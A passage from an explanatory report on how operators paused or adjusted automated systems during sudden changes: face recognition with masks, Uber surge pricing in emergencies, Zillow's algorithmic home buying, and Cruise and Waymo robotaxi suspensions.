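Deepglint's and Innovatrics' algorithms were almost equally accurate on unmasked faces, but with a typical mask, Innovatrics' failed about nine times as often as Deepglint's. An operator therefore could not have predicted its software's accuracy on masked faces from its accuracy on unmasked ones.

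For the median algorithm, a mask below the nose multiplied false non-matches by about 10, a typical mask by 25, and one that reached near the eyes by 36. Wide masks caused about twice as many failures as round ones. Most algorithms did worse with black masks than with light-blue ones, and Ngan and colleagues did not know why. Some software could not find a face in the picture or extract a template from it.

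False matches became slightly rarer, usually by less than half, probably because a masked face looks less like any unmasked photo, including photos of other people, so fewer impostors reach the same threshold. The counting method also contributed, because the test recorded a low similarity score when the software failed to make a template, which raises false non-matches and lowers false matches.

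### Newer algorithms and real masks

*Part 6B* of the same series (Ngan, Grother and Hanaoka, 2020), dated 30 November 2020, covered 65 algorithms that developers had submitted since mid-March. Their median false non-match rate with masks was about 25% lower than that of the older algorithms, and some developers had cut their rates by as much as a factor of ten. The best algorithms rejected 2.4% to 5% of masked faces, about as many as the best software of mid-2017 had rejected without masks. But some algorithms that were good with uncovered faces still rejected 10% to 40% of masked ones.

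The 25% improvement comes from comparing two groups of algorithms from partly different developers, so it does not show how much a typical product improved. Ngan and colleagues also did not know which of the new algorithms were designed to handle masks.

One way to build face recognition software for both masked and unmasked faces is to have it check for a mask first. If neither photo shows one, the software compares whole faces. Otherwise, it compares only the area around the eyes.

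In the follow-up, most algorithms also produced 10 to 100 times as many false matches at the same threshold when both photos showed masks, a danger the first test could not have revealed. A system that normally accepts 1 impostor in 100,000 would instead accept between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 1,000. This could happen at an airport that compares a masked photo taken at check-in with another taken at the gate. Only two algorithms, from Idemia and Pensees, kept false matches roughly constant whichever photos showed masks. Idemia's older algorithm had performed poorly in the first test.

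A dark mask can also cause a camera to overexpose the skin around the eyes, an effect that drawn masks don't reproduce. In the autumn of 2020, the US Department of Homeland Security tested real masks on 582 volunteers in a mock airport, using six camera systems and 13 matching systems. The median system identified about 77% of masked volunteers and the best identified 96%, Biometric Update reports. Many of the failures happened before matching, because cameras failed to photograph 14% of the masked volunteers, according to VentureBeat.

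NIST had postponed comparing demographic groups, but the department's test compared results by race. The best systems matched everyone in every racial group without masks, but every system matched fewer than 95% of Black volunteers when they wore masks, as Biometric Update also reports. An operator that relied on an overall success rate could have missed this difference.

### Why trying again does not help

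When face recognition fails on a phone, people usually try again. This works if the cause was poor lighting or an awkward angle, because the next photo will probably be better. But a mask hides the same features every time, so Ngan and colleagues warned that a second attempt might not help if the failure was a systematic property of the algorithm.

If software rejects 5% of attempts and each rejection is independent, the chance of five in a row is 0.05⁵, or about 1 in 3 million. If instead the same 5% of people fail every time, 5% will still be locked out after five attempts. Real failures with masks will fall somewhere between these extremes, but the NIST error rates are for single comparisons, so they can't be used to estimate where.

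### Two years until iPhones recognised masked owners

Apple's *Face ID Security* (2017) explains that Face ID, the company's face recognition system, requires the passcode after five failed attempts. Because this limit was in place before the pandemic, masked owners in the spring of 2020 could always unlock their phones, but only after waiting a few seconds for Face ID to fail.

Apple first responded by removing that wait. MacRumors' *iOS 13.5 Beta Makes It Easier to Unlock an iPhone With Passcode* (2020) described the change in a test version on 29 April. If the owner swiped up while wearing a mask, the phone now showed the passcode screen immediately. Apple released the public version on 20 May, according to MacRumors (2020). In effect, each phone paused face recognition when it detected a mask and resumed it when the mask came off.

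| Date | What Apple released | What the owner needed |
|---|---|---|
| 20 May 2020 | A faster route to the passcode | A phone with Face ID |
| 26 April 2021 | Unlocking with the help of an Apple Watch | iPhone X or later, and a watch |
| 14 March 2022 | Face ID that works with a mask | iPhone 12 or later |

Even with the faster passcode, many people still preferred to uncover their faces. On 7 August 2020, the head of New York's public transport agency, the Metropolitan Transportation Authority, wrote to Apple's chief executive that passengers were taking off their masks to unlock their phones (MTA, 2020). *New York's public transit asks Apple to solve this iPhone problem* (Porter, 2020) reported that this continued despite Apple's update. Lowering a mask was a quick fix for the phone's owner but exposed other passengers on a crowded train to a risk of infection, which a phone maker looking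 only at unlocking times would not have seen.

The 2021 update let a phone rely on an unlocked Apple Watch on the owner's wrist when unlocking. Apple (2021) said the watch tapped the owner's wrist whenever the phone unlocked this way. That tap could alert the owner if somebody else had picked up the phone.

Apple released a version of Face ID that worked with a mask and didn't need an Apple Watch on 14 March 2022, according to TechRadar's *iOS 15.4 release date, news, features and compatible iPhones*. This was two years and a day after the United States declared a national emergency over COVID-19, and almost 22 months after the faster passcode prompt. By then, American states, cities and schools were lifting their mask rules, as KFF Health News' *One Of Life’s Little Annoyances Solved* noted. The feature required an iPhone 12 or later, so people who still had the phones they owned in early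 2020 could not use it.

Security probably accounts for some of the delay. Software that uses only the area around the eyes has less information to tell people apart, and Apple could not lower the threshold for a match without making phones easier for strangers to open. Apple puts the chance that a random person could unlock a phone at less than 1 in 1 million, even with the mask option on.

### Passport gates sent masked travellers to an officer

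The United Kingdom had 263 automatic passport gates in early 2021. Neal (2022), the country's independent inspector of borders, found in *An inspection of ePassport gates* that passengers who kept their masks on often could not get through, and that this lengthened queues at the desk where officers check people the gates reject. One Home Office team told inspectors that the rejection rate had "gone up exponentially", but the report contains no figures for the increase.

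Some masked passengers got through the gates. Staff at one location suspected that the gates were using a lower match threshold because of the pandemic. The Home Office told Neal that it had not changed the threshold since 2013. It also said that every masked passenger it had recorded passing through a gate was the genuine passport holder, which officials took as evidence that the software worked.

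This evidence is weaker than it sounds because an impostor who passed unnoticed would not appear in those records. Neal raised the possibility that some masked passengers had gone through undetected. Officials also cited the NIST tests, which suggest that a mask makes a chance match with an uncovered passport photo slightly less likely. But results differed widely between algorithms, and NIST advised operators to test their own software on people wearing real masks.

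Officials saw an advantage in the gates' old software because it rejected so many masked people, who then had to see an officer. They expected newer software to need closer monitoring, since it might accept a person based on the eye area alone. Installing more accurate software could therefore mean that officers checked fewer masked people.

Some British airports switched off their face recognition gates during the pandemic because of health forms, not masks. Officers had to check each passenger's form by hand, and the gates could not read the forms. Border Force headquarters disagreed with this use of staff and told inspectors that airports should prioritise the gates.

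From early 2021, US airport security officers asked travellers to lower their masks briefly for identity checks (TSA, 2021). The border agency, CBP, had a similar rule (CBP, 2021). CBP says in the Biometrics Institute's *20-year Anniversary Report* that it sped up its introduction of face matching in 2020 because travellers could use it without touching anything.

CBP's system processed at least 23 million people in the 2020 financial year, with a match rate of 97%, according to Biometric Update's *CBP built out more face biometrics capabilities during COVID doldrums of 2020*. The match rate doesn't show how well the system handled masks, because the financial year began in October 2019 and included months of ordinary travel, and many later travellers may have lowered their masks.

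### Why operators did not need to halt the software

When a traveller lowers a mask for a few seconds, the software gets the kind of face it was built for. For border agencies, correcting the input this way was quicker than replacing the model, and it kept the gates useful for everyone who cooperated. Few other sudden changes in the world can be handled like this. Michigan's hospital, for example, had no similar way to correct the inputs to its sepsis model when patients had COVID-19.

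Face recognition could also be stopped for one person at a time, as when a phone asks for a passcode or a gate sends someone to an officer. This requires no decision from headquarters, which suited the British gates because the monthly performance data could be five weeks old when it reached headquarters. Apple likewise released its faster passcode prompt two months before NIST published the first error rates for masked faces.

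This arrangement works only for errors that the user notices and wants to correct. A person the software wrongly rejects will complain or use the fallback, but an impostor it wrongly accepts has reason to keep quiet. When the stored photo showed an uncovered face, masks mainly caused wrongful rejections, so operators could reasonably leave the software on. The case for pausing a system that stored masked photos would have been much stronger, because false matches could have risen up to a hundredfold without any user complaining.

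### Masked recognition in 2026

Apple's *Use Face ID while wearing a mask with iPhone 12 and later* still describes the 2022 feature as an option that owners must turn on and set up with a new face scan. The feature does not work with the phone held sideways and may fail if the mask sits too close to the eyes. When it came out, most Android owners still had to take off their masks or unlock their phones another way, according to AARP, an American organisation for older people.

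British border control still asks people to uncover their faces. The government's *Problems with ePassport gates (eGates)*, updated on 3 November 2026, lists keeping a mask on among the reasons a gate may fail to identify someone. When that happens, an officer checks the traveller, as before.

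## Surge fares and automated home buying, 2014 to 2021

A rider whose taxi fare quadruples during an emergency notices immediately, as masked phone owners did, but cannot get around the problem by typing a passcode and has to wait for the company to change its prices. Uber, the ride-hailing company, has switched off its automatic price rises after several attacks, taking 42 minutes in one case and hours in another. In 2021, Zillow, an American property website that used software to buy homes, paid too much for them. This mistake was harder to notice because the sellers had no reason to complain, and Zillow learned of it for certain only when it resold the homes months later.

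### Why surge pricing treats an emergency like a busy evening

Uber's app automatically raises the fare when people in an area request more rides than the available drivers can serve, a practice the company calls surge pricing or dynamic pricing. In *An Apology*, Curran (2014) explains on Uber's behalf that the higher fare encourages more drivers to go where people want rides. It also leads some passengers to wait or find another way home.

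Surge pricing works reasonably well when a concert ends. After an attack, many people may also request rides from a small area at once, and the algorithm raises fares in the same way because it measures demand, not the reason for it. But the higher fare then does less good, because passengers fleeing danger cannot easily wait and drivers may struggle to reach them if police have closed roads. A check on the algorithm's inputs might find nothing unusual, since they can look like those of any busy evening, but the emergency changes what fares customers will accept and sometimes what fares the law allows.

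### New York's cap on emergency fares

Uber's prices doubled during Hurricane Sandy in 2012, according to The Conversation. In July 2014 the company agreed with New York's attorney general to limit fares during "abnormal disruptions of the market". Uber must stay within the range of prices it charged in the preceding 60 days, excluding the three highest, according to Associated Press' *NY reaches price limit deal with car service Uber* (2014). For example, if the four highest prices were 5, 4, 3.5 and 3 times the normal fare, the cap would be 3 times the normal fare.

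Fox Business' *Car Service Uber, New York AG Reach Deal on Emergency Pricing* reports that the agreement between Uber and New York's attorney general took effect immediately and ran for three years. The agreement applied a law against price gouging that New York passed in the 1970s because heating oil prices were rising.

Such a cap overrides the algorithm with a fixed rule but keeps part of the incentive for drivers. It suits storms, which forecasters can usually predict. The Christian Science Monitor's *Uber, learning from Sandy, caps surge pricing during blizzard* reports that Uber capped fares in New York at 2.8 times the normal rate as a blizzard approached in January 2015. An attack isn't forecast, so someone at the company has to notice it and decide that it counts as an emergency. Uber's policy also covered only the United States.

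### Sydney in 2014 and London in 2017

On 15 December 2014, a gunman took hostages in a café in central Sydney. CNN (2014) reported that Uber's fares quadrupled as people rushed to leave the area. CBS News' *Uber price "surge" draws fire amid Sydney standoff* adds that the minimum fare was briefly 100 Australian dollars.

Riders complained on Twitter. Several hours into the siege, Uber's Sydney office defended the fares as a way to bring in drivers, according to Netimperative (2014). Within an hour, the company backed down and offered free rides and refunds, The Conversation reports. Uber later apologized, saying that it had not stopped surge pricing immediately and that "this was the wrong decision".

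None of these accounts gives the exact time surge pricing ended. The delay was at least partly a choice, because staff already knew about the higher fares and were explaining them in public. The complaints persuaded the company to stop.

Uber acted faster when three men attacked people on and around London Bridge on 3 June 2017. The first emergency calls came at 10:08 p.m., according to KERO, an American television station. Uber said it had switched off surge pricing near the attack by 10:50 p.m. and across central London by 11:40 p.m., 42 and 92 minutes after the first calls.

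A spokesperson told Snopes (2017), a fact-checking website, that Uber had acted before the first police statement. Snopes found that this was true only of the statement on the police website. The police had posted a warning on Twitter at 10:28 p.m., 22 minutes before Uber first switched off surge fares. Anyone who walked out of the first area before requesting a ride could still have been charged surge fares until 11:40.

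These switch-off times come from Uber, and some riders disputed them. ITPro's *Uber refunds journeys during London Bridge terror attack* reports claims on Twitter that surge pricing lasted past midnight. Digital Trends reports that, after a 2016 bombing in New York, riders were still complaining about higher fares hours after Uber had announced that surge pricing was off. Some of them may have posted long after their trips.

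Switching off surge pricing is a mild pause, because the app keeps matching riders with drivers at the normal fare. Uber went further in London and made rides from the affected area free. Without surge pricing, fewer drivers may come. A company can avoid this by paying drivers extra from its own funds, which costs little if the emergency is small and short.

### Later emergencies and Spain's ban

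Uber now has staff whose job includes deciding when to cap surge fares. According to Uber, when one of its regional security centres determines that a major emergency "may have occurred", it can cap prices in the area immediately, so staff can act on a suspicion. But the algorithm can still raise fares before they step in. *Uber and Lyft halt surge pricing after New York City shooting* (Davalos, 2022) reports that after a shooting on the Brooklyn subway in April 2022, fares on both services rose before the companies switched off surge pricing nearby.

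In late 2024, after deadly floods in Valencia, Spain banned companies with dynamic prices from raising them in response to demand from people in urgent need or at risk. Fares still rose during the blackout of April 2025. A trip from Madrid to the suburb of Alcorcón that normally cost about €25 cost €90, according to a journalist quoted by Madrid Secreto. The ride company Cabify said that higher fares had applied for a time before it urgently returned to its standard price. In Barcelona, the increases differed greatly between companies: Cabify's prices rose by 300%, Uber's by 116% and Bolt's by 30%, according to The Spanish Eye.

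A month later the government opened an investigation, with possible fines of up to €100,000 or six times the illicit profit. The investigation focuses on regions where the authorities had formally declared an emergency, according to *Consumo abre una investigación a las plataformas VTC por posibles subidas* (2025), from Spain's Ministry of Consumer Affairs. A formal declaration is a clear legal test, but it may take hours, while fares can rise within minutes. In February 2026 the government added a measure to limit prices in emergencies, which La Moncloa (2026) linked to reports of abusive prices after a train accident. The measure ceased to apply within weeks, according to Ara.

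After a rail breakdown in March 2023, New South Wales, the Australian state that includes Sydney, agreed with Uber to limit surge pricing during serious transport failures. The agreement kept some surge pricing to attract drivers, according to the NSW Government's *The Minns Labor Government and Uber reach Australian first agreement to improve*. New York took a similar approach in 2014.

### How Zillow's offers depended on a forecast

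Zillow is best known for the Zestimate, an automatic estimate of what a home is worth today. In April 2018 it launched Zillow Offers, which bought homes for cash, made light repairs and put them back on the market. Such companies are known as iBuyers. Sellers got a quick, certain sale, and Zillow took on the risk that the home's price would change before it found a buyer.

Zillow's offer for a home depended on a forecast of the home's price three to six months later. The company wanted to earn a small return for making sales easier, not to bet on house prices. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, it said it aimed to be "a market maker, not a market risk taker". Zillow (2021) told investors on a call that its targets required results within 2 percentage points of breaking even.

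A simplified example shows how little room this left. If a home is worth V today and prices grow at a yearly rate g, the profit on reselling it after t months is

profit = V · (1 + g)^(t/12) − C − P

where P is the price Zillow paid and C is the cost of repairs, ownership and resale. Suppose that Zillow pays $400,000 for a home worth exactly that, has costs of $21,000 and sells after four months. The growth rates below come from Lambert (2021), in *Zillow closes troubled home-flipping business amid a ‘decelerating’ housing market*. The first is the record growth in US house prices over the year to August 2021, and the others are two forecasts for 2022. The costs are invented.

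| Yearly growth in prices | Sale price after four months | Profit or loss |
|---|---|---|
| 19.9% (record pace) | $425,000 | +$4,000 |
| 7.9% (Fannie Mae's forecast) | $410,000 | −$11,000 |
| 1.9% (CoreLogic's forecast) | $402,500 | −$18,500 |

If Zillow assumes that the record pace will continue and growth slows to 7.9%, the home sells for 3.5% less than forecast, which turns the expected profit of 1% into a loss of almost 3%, outside the limit. House prices rise in all three rows, so Zillow could lose money in a healthy market just because prices grew more slowly than it expected.

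The errors also do not cancel out, because sellers are more likely to accept an offer that is too high. Suppose that half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and that sellers accept 15% of the high offers and 5% of the low ones. The company then buys from 10% of sellers, about the share of serious sellers who accepted Zillow's offers. Three quarters of its purchases are overpriced, and its average overpayment is

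0.75 × 5% − 0.25 × 5% = 2.5%

Even if a model's estimates were right on average across all offers, the company would still overpay for the homes it bought unless it lowered its offers to compensate.

### Forecasts that missed in both directions

The pandemic first froze the housing market and then drove prices up at an unprecedented rate. Revenue from Zillow Offers averaged about $610 million a quarter in the first half of 2020 and fell to $186 million in the third quarter (Zillow, 2021). Since Zillow sells homes some months after buying them, the drop suggests that it bought few homes that spring.

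The boom that followed made Zillow's forecasts too low, so homes sold for more than expected. Rich Barton, Zillow's chief executive, later said that results had strayed in both directions by more than the company had thought possible. An unexpectedly large profit was therefore also a sign of forecasting error, which a company that looks only for losses would overlook.

GeekWire reports that Zillow's home purchases more than doubled from the first quarter of 2021 to the second, and more than doubled again in the third, to 9,680 homes. Zillow sold only 3,032 homes in the third quarter, so its stock grew from 3,142 to 9,790. (Builder's *Zillow to Exit iBuyer Space, Shutter Zillow Offers Program* (2021) gives sales of 3,036, but only the lower figure matches the change in stock.) Zillow bought more than three homes for each one it sold that quarter, so it could not yet check the forecasts behind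 most of those purchases against resale prices.

### From a pause to a closure in 16 days

On 17 October 2021 Bloomberg reported that Zillow was pausing new offers on homes for the rest of the year. The company blamed a shortage of workers and supplies, which had left it with a backlog of renovations and closings. On the morning of 2 November its board decided to close the home-buying business for good, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Zillow’s flipping halt marks major collapse in housing push*.

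Zillow wrote down the value of its homes by about $304 million because it had paid more for them than it now expected to recover. The write-down was about $31,000 for each home it held. Zillow was trying to sell about 7,000 homes for $2.8 billion, or $400,000 each, so the average write-down was close to 8% of a home's price. The company also announced that it would cut about a quarter of its staff, or roughly 2,000 people.

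Zillow had to keep buying homes after the pause because it had contracts to honour. It had already agreed to buy another 8,200, according to Bisnow's *Zillow To Shut Down Tech-Enabled Home-Flipping Operation, Slash Workforce By 25%* (2021), and expected to lose a further $240 million to $265 million in the fourth quarter, mainly on such homes. Much of the cost of the model's last offers therefore came after the pause. Uber, by contrast, can switch off surge pricing and refund the fares.

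By early December Zillow had signed contracts to sell more than half of the homes it had bought, according to The Real Deal (2021). It had no plan to restart buying homes. Barton said the business would be consistently profitable only if it were much larger, and that at that size a wrong forecast could eventually endanger the whole company.

### Why Zillow paid too much

Zillow first blamed a lack of workers, which explains part of the trouble. Its revenue from homes was $1.2 billion in the third quarter, compared with about $1.45 billion expected, and the company attributed the gap mainly to limits on how many homes it could renovate and resell. But RealTrends notes that Zillow had not emphasised labour shortages before October, and in August the company was still planning to buy more homes. A company that triples its stock in three months would have a backlog in almost any labour market.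 Slow repairs also cannot explain why Zillow had to list homes for less than it had paid.

KeyBanc analysts found that 66% of 650 Zillow homes they looked at were listed for less than Zillow had paid, with an average discount of 4.5%. In Austin, Zillow's homes were listed at an average of 7% below cost, according to a Bank of America analysis reported by Fortune (2021). National prices were still rising, so a home bought at market value should usually have been worth at least as much a few months later. Zillow had probably overpaid for many homes, although prices had begun to fall in some places.

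Barton said in November that house prices had proved far less predictable than Zillow had believed. This is certainly part of the explanation, and other forecasters had similar trouble. But it doesn't show whether the software had set the excessive prices or managers had raised them.

Shareholders who sued Zillow allege that managers overrode its pricing algorithm to buy more homes. A 2022 order by the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington sets out their claims. In February 2021 Zillow began using the Zestimate as an initial offer in some markets, which allegedly removed a human pricing expert from the process. By June, according to Law Street Media's *Zillow Offers Securities Suit to Proceed After One Claim Dismissed*, the algorithms were underestimating how fast prices were rising, and Zillow missed its targets for buying homes. To catch up, it allegedly started "Project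 Ketchup", in which it offered far more than its model suggested. According to the complaint, published by the law firm Kessler Topaz, Zillow did this by putting "overlays" on top of the algorithm. Banks did the same with their credit models in 2020.

These are allegations, although former employees support some of them. In December 2022 the court dismissed part of the case and let the rest proceed, according to the Stanford Securities Class Action Clearinghouse. At that stage a judge decides only whether the claims would be enough if they were true. Zillow may also have caused some of its own labour shortage. Shearman & Sterling's *Western District Of Washington Largely Declines To Dismiss Putative Class Action* notes the shareholders' claim that some contractors refused or delayed jobs after Zillow cut their pay.

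The model's errors and the managers' alleged overlays are consistent with each other. If the model's offers were too low in June, it made sense for managers to raise them. The same increase would become too large once price growth slowed, but a manager who had to meet a purchase target would have little reason to remove it. Zillow had publicly projected sales of 5,000 homes a month by 2024, and in the third quarter of 2021 it was buying about 3,200 a month. A pause would have made that goal harder to meet. Zillow's funders also did not force it to stop, as funders had forced some online lenders to do in 2020, because it still had $3.2 billion in cash and investments at the end of September.

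Zillow describes its target of staying within 2 percentage points of breaking even as a goal for results, not a rule that blocked new purchases. So although the target could have limited the damage, it may have had as little effect as Knight Capital's unconnected position limit.

### Rivals that adjusted without stopping

Zillow's two largest rivals, Opendoor and Offerpad, faced the same housing market and did not close. Bisnow, citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that they began to cut back on purchases during the summer. The clearest evidence is from Phoenix, where *iBuying is Hard* (2021), an analysis of the industry, found that the median price the two rivals paid peaked in August and fell in September, in line with the market. The median price Zillow paid kept rising, to $65,000 above the market median. Larger or better homes could explain part of that gap, but they less easily explain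 why Zillow's prices rose while its rivals' fell.

The pullback was local, or at least too small to show in the national totals. Offerpad reported a 258% increase in purchases in the third quarter, to 2,753 homes, according to The Real Deal (2021), and Opendoor was raising billions of dollars to buy more. *iBuyer Market Share Rockets to New High* (2021) found that Opendoor also grew quickly that quarter, while its loss per home shrank. Rapid growth alone does not explain Zillow's losses. Its rivals seem to have done better by lowering their offers where the market was cooling. Lowering offers is a smaller step than a pause and easier to take early.

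### An emergency in public and a slowdown in the sales data

Uber first learned of the London attack from outside the company, as police, ambulance staff and reporters announced it within minutes and riders complained about the fares. Staff only had to decide where to switch off surge pricing. They risked little by switching it off too widely, because they could turn it back on the same night. A visible emergency does not always lead staff to suspend surge pricing. In Sydney, they knew about the siege for hours and still believed that the higher fares were helping.

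No single event marked the turn in the housing market. Prices kept rising, but more slowly, and the slowdown began at different times in different cities. If it began in Phoenix in August, Zillow took about two months to pause buying. Sellers whom Zillow overpaid did not complain, and the company could confirm each mistake only when it resold the home.

However, Zillow could compare a home's asking price with what it had paid as soon as it listed the home, without waiting for the resale. KeyBanc's analysts made this comparison from outside the company, and Zillow could have made it earlier and for every home.

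The share of sellers who accepted an offer would have been an even faster measure, available within days. A sudden rise in that share can mean the offers are too high, but it also helps a company meet a purchase target, so managers may welcome it. In August 2021, as purchases accelerated, Barton told investors that Zillow Offers was "proving attractive to sellers even in this sizzling-hot seller's market".

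## Driverless car services suspended, 2023 to 2026

The operator of a robotaxi cannot simply disconnect the software, because the software drives the car. Uber can switch off surge pricing while its drivers carry on driving. A robotaxi that stops in traffic may block a junction or an ambulance, so the operator has to find somewhere for it to go.

Two companies have had to stop driverless car services in California: Cruise, then owned by General Motors, and Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issues and can suspend permits for driverless cars. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, oversees recalls.

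### How a robotaxi gets help

When the software cannot choose a safe action, the car slows down, stops or pulls over. If it still cannot continue, it sends a request to a remote helper, who reviews the situation and tells the car what to do. If that fails, staff travel to the car and move it. Robotaxi companies around the world use remote staff to varying degrees, according to a news report carried by LexisNexis. Waymo calls its helpers "fleet response" agents.

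This arrangement works well for a single car facing a double-parked lorry. It is less reliable if stopping or pulling over is dangerous, or if many cars need a helper at once. It also depends on the software detecting the problem, so a car whose software misclassifies a closed lane as open will drive on without requesting help.

### Cruise stops after a collision, October 2023

On 2 October 2023 a human driver hit a pedestrian in central San Francisco. The impact threw the pedestrian into the next lane, where a Cruise robotaxi could not stop in time, as Fox Business' *California suspends Cruise's autonomous robotaxis* describes. After the collision the car tried to pull over. It dragged the pedestrian 20 feet, according to Silicon Republic's *California suspends Cruise’s robotaxi permit over safety risks* (2023).

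Pulling over after a crash is usually sensible because it clears the lane. Here it made the injuries worse, because the software moved the car with a person underneath. This was a rare combination of events that the software handled badly, and it could have happened on almost any street. Nothing about San Francisco's streets had changed that day, so it was not a world shift.

The DMV had already restricted Cruise once, in August, when it halved the company's limit of 300 driverless cars in San Francisco after one of them hit a fire engine (NACS's *Cruise Self-Driving Cars Suspended in San Francisco* (2023)). Halving a fleet roughly halves the opportunities for a serious mistake but doesn't change how the remaining cars drive.

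On 24 October, 22 days after the collision, the California DMV suspended Cruise's permits to carry the public and to test without a driver. Its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023) cites four legal grounds: the cars' performance made them unsafe for the public, Cruise had misrepresented safety information, testing posed an unreasonable risk, and immediate suspension was needed to protect people on the road.

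The DMV said Cruise had failed to disclose full details of the collision, KQED reports. Cruise replied that it had shared its video promptly. The dispute may help explain the 22 days between the collision and the suspension, because a regulator depends largely on the operator's recordings to find out what a driverless car did.

Cruise first announced a pause only in San Francisco. Within days it halted its driverless cars across the United States, including places where the DMV had no authority. In November it recalled its software to make the cars stay where they were after a similar crash.

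The suspension had no end date. The DMV gave Cruise a list of steps towards getting its permits back and let it continue testing with a safety driver. Cruise never resumed driverless rides in California. General Motors stopped funding its robotaxi business in December 2024. According to a later California State Assembly paper, Cruise was the only company to have lost both driverless permits.

### The San Francisco power cut, December 2025

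On Saturday 20 December 2025 a power cut hit nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. This was clearly a sudden change in the world, unlike the Cruise collision.

Waymo had designed its cars to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, according to its *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). Sometimes, however, a car first asks a remote helper to confirm that it should go. These requests are normally rare, but during the power cut many arrived at once. The helpers fell behind, and cars waited for answers in streets that were already jammed.

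Waymo says its cars passed more than 7,000 dark traffic signals that day, presumably counting a junction again each time a car crossed it. It does not say how many cars got stuck or how long they waited, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from this figure.

Some robotaxis also blocked other robotaxis. A commentary from Stanford CIS, a research centre on technology and law, points out that helpers may then need to free the cars in a particular order. This is difficult if the remote system handles each car separately.

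As the power cut continued and officials urged people to stay off the streets, Waymo paused its service in the area. It told the cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves. City officials had asked for the cars to be removed, according to the Particle.news digest *Waymo Announces Fleet Updates After San Francisco Blackout Stalled Robotaxis*, so the decision may not have been entirely Waymo's. Waymo's account doesn't give the time of the pause, so it is unknown how long the company took to pause service.

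On 23 December, Waymo announced that it would give its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights "more decisively". It would also revise its emergency procedures and its training for police and fire crews. Particle.news reported that the service was running again while the new software was still being sent to the fleet. The return of electricity, rather than a finished fix, therefore seems to have made the restart possible.

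### An illustration: why a power cut overwhelms remote helpers

Waymo has not said how many helpers were on duty, so the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose a company has 600 cars on the road and each needs help once every five hours (300 minutes) on average. The helpers would receive 600/300 = 2 requests a minute. Six helpers who each take one minute per request could answer six a minute.

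When the cars' problems are unrelated, requests arrive at random. A standard formula from queueing theory gives the chance that a request has to wait. Let c be the number of helpers and a the average number who are busy, here 6 and 2:

P(wait) = B / (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + B), where B = (a^c / c!) · c/(c − a)

The result is about 2%. The company could reasonably conclude that six helpers are plenty.

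Suppose the power then fails, and each car meets a dark traffic light every two minutes. If a car requests confirmation at one light in ten, it sends a request every 20 minutes. The fleet of 600 cars then sends 30 requests a minute, five times as many as the helpers can answer.

The queue does not grow forever, because a car that is waiting sends no further requests. It levels off when the cars still moving send exactly six requests a minute, which happens when 120 are moving. If M is the number of moving cars t minutes after the power cut, then approximately

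M = 120 + 480 · e^(−t/20)

| Minutes after the power cut | Cars moving | Cars stopped |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 600 | 0 |
| 10 | 411 | 189 |
| 30 | 227 | 373 |
| 60 | 144 | 456 |
| Eventually | 120 | 480 |

By the end, each stopped car waits about 480/6 = 80 minutes for an answer. Real delays would probably be longer, because stopped cars block others and a helper needs more time to understand a jammed junction.

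The six helpers had been enough before because unrelated problems rarely happen at the same time. A power cut gives every car the same problem at once, so the spare capacity that covers random variation is far too small. Waymo's helpers were at work but had too many questions to answer, whereas YouTube's human reviewers were missing in 2020.

Staffing for the worst day would take more than 30 helpers, most of whom would have nothing to do on other days. Reducing requests for help is cheaper. If cars requested help at one dark traffic light in 100 instead of one in ten, the fleet would send three requests a minute, which six helpers could handle. Waymo's software update takes this approach, but it means people check fewer of the cars' decisions just when the streets are unusual.

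The company could also take cars off the road early. In the example, six helpers can keep only about 120 cars moving, however many are in service. If the company quickly withdrew the other 480, it would still carry about as many passengers, without leaving hundreds of stopped cars in the way. But it would have to act in the first few minutes, because a car already waiting for an answer cannot drive itself to a depot.

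California's 2026 rules let local emergency officials declare a zone that driverless cars must leave or avoid, according to Sierra Daily News. The company must direct its fleet to comply within two minutes, according to California Insider's *New California DMV Rules Allow Autonomous Vehicles to Be Cited*. In a power cut, this should keep other cars from entering the area without power, but it would do little for those already stuck there.

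### Waymo's first freeway pause, spring 2026

Waymo began offering the public rides on freeways in late 2025. In April 2026 its cars drove past signs marking closed freeway ramps in Phoenix and into planned construction zones, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed, the company's internal Field Safety Committee began a review on 20 April and restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved how its cars identified and responded to closures.

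Despite the improvement, on 18 May seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where construction was under way. The committee met the next day and restricted freeway driving again, this time until engineers had found and addressed the causes. The cars continued to operate on city streets (Alvarez, 2026, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis and pulls them from highways*).

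Waymo found two causes. The software sometimes failed to recognise a construction zone, and it sometimes prioritised avoiding another hazard over staying out of the closed lane. Remote helpers are a weak safeguard against either mistake, because the mistake itself may keep the software from requesting help.

On 8 June, Waymo's Safety Board decided to recall 3,871 cars, which had already been off the freeways for 20 days. A robotaxi recall is mostly a legal record of a defect and its repair, as Waymo owns every car and installs the new software itself. The new software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority and slowed the car if it might be inside one. Waymo also made it easier for helpers to assist a car that had entered a zone.

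Waymo did not roll back to an earlier version. The recall covers systems produced since March 2022, so earlier software might not have done any better.

Waymo began installing the repair on 16 June and began returning to freeways on 25 June, 37 days after the pause. Inquisitr's *Waymo suspends freeway operations across its markets* (2026) dates the return to July, perhaps because it was gradual.

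### California bans Waymo from freeways, November 2026

The June repair did not end the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight incidents with Waymo's cars in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. Nobody was hurt, and the cars did not hit anything.

On 5 November three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were holding back traffic while workers cleared debris. In *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*, Potter describes a widely shared video in which an officer swerves in front of the car to slow it down.

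On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on any California freeway. It called the freeway service an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars had repeatedly entered construction zones where people were working. The ban became public only on 17 November, when the DMV confirmed it by e-mail, according to *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026).

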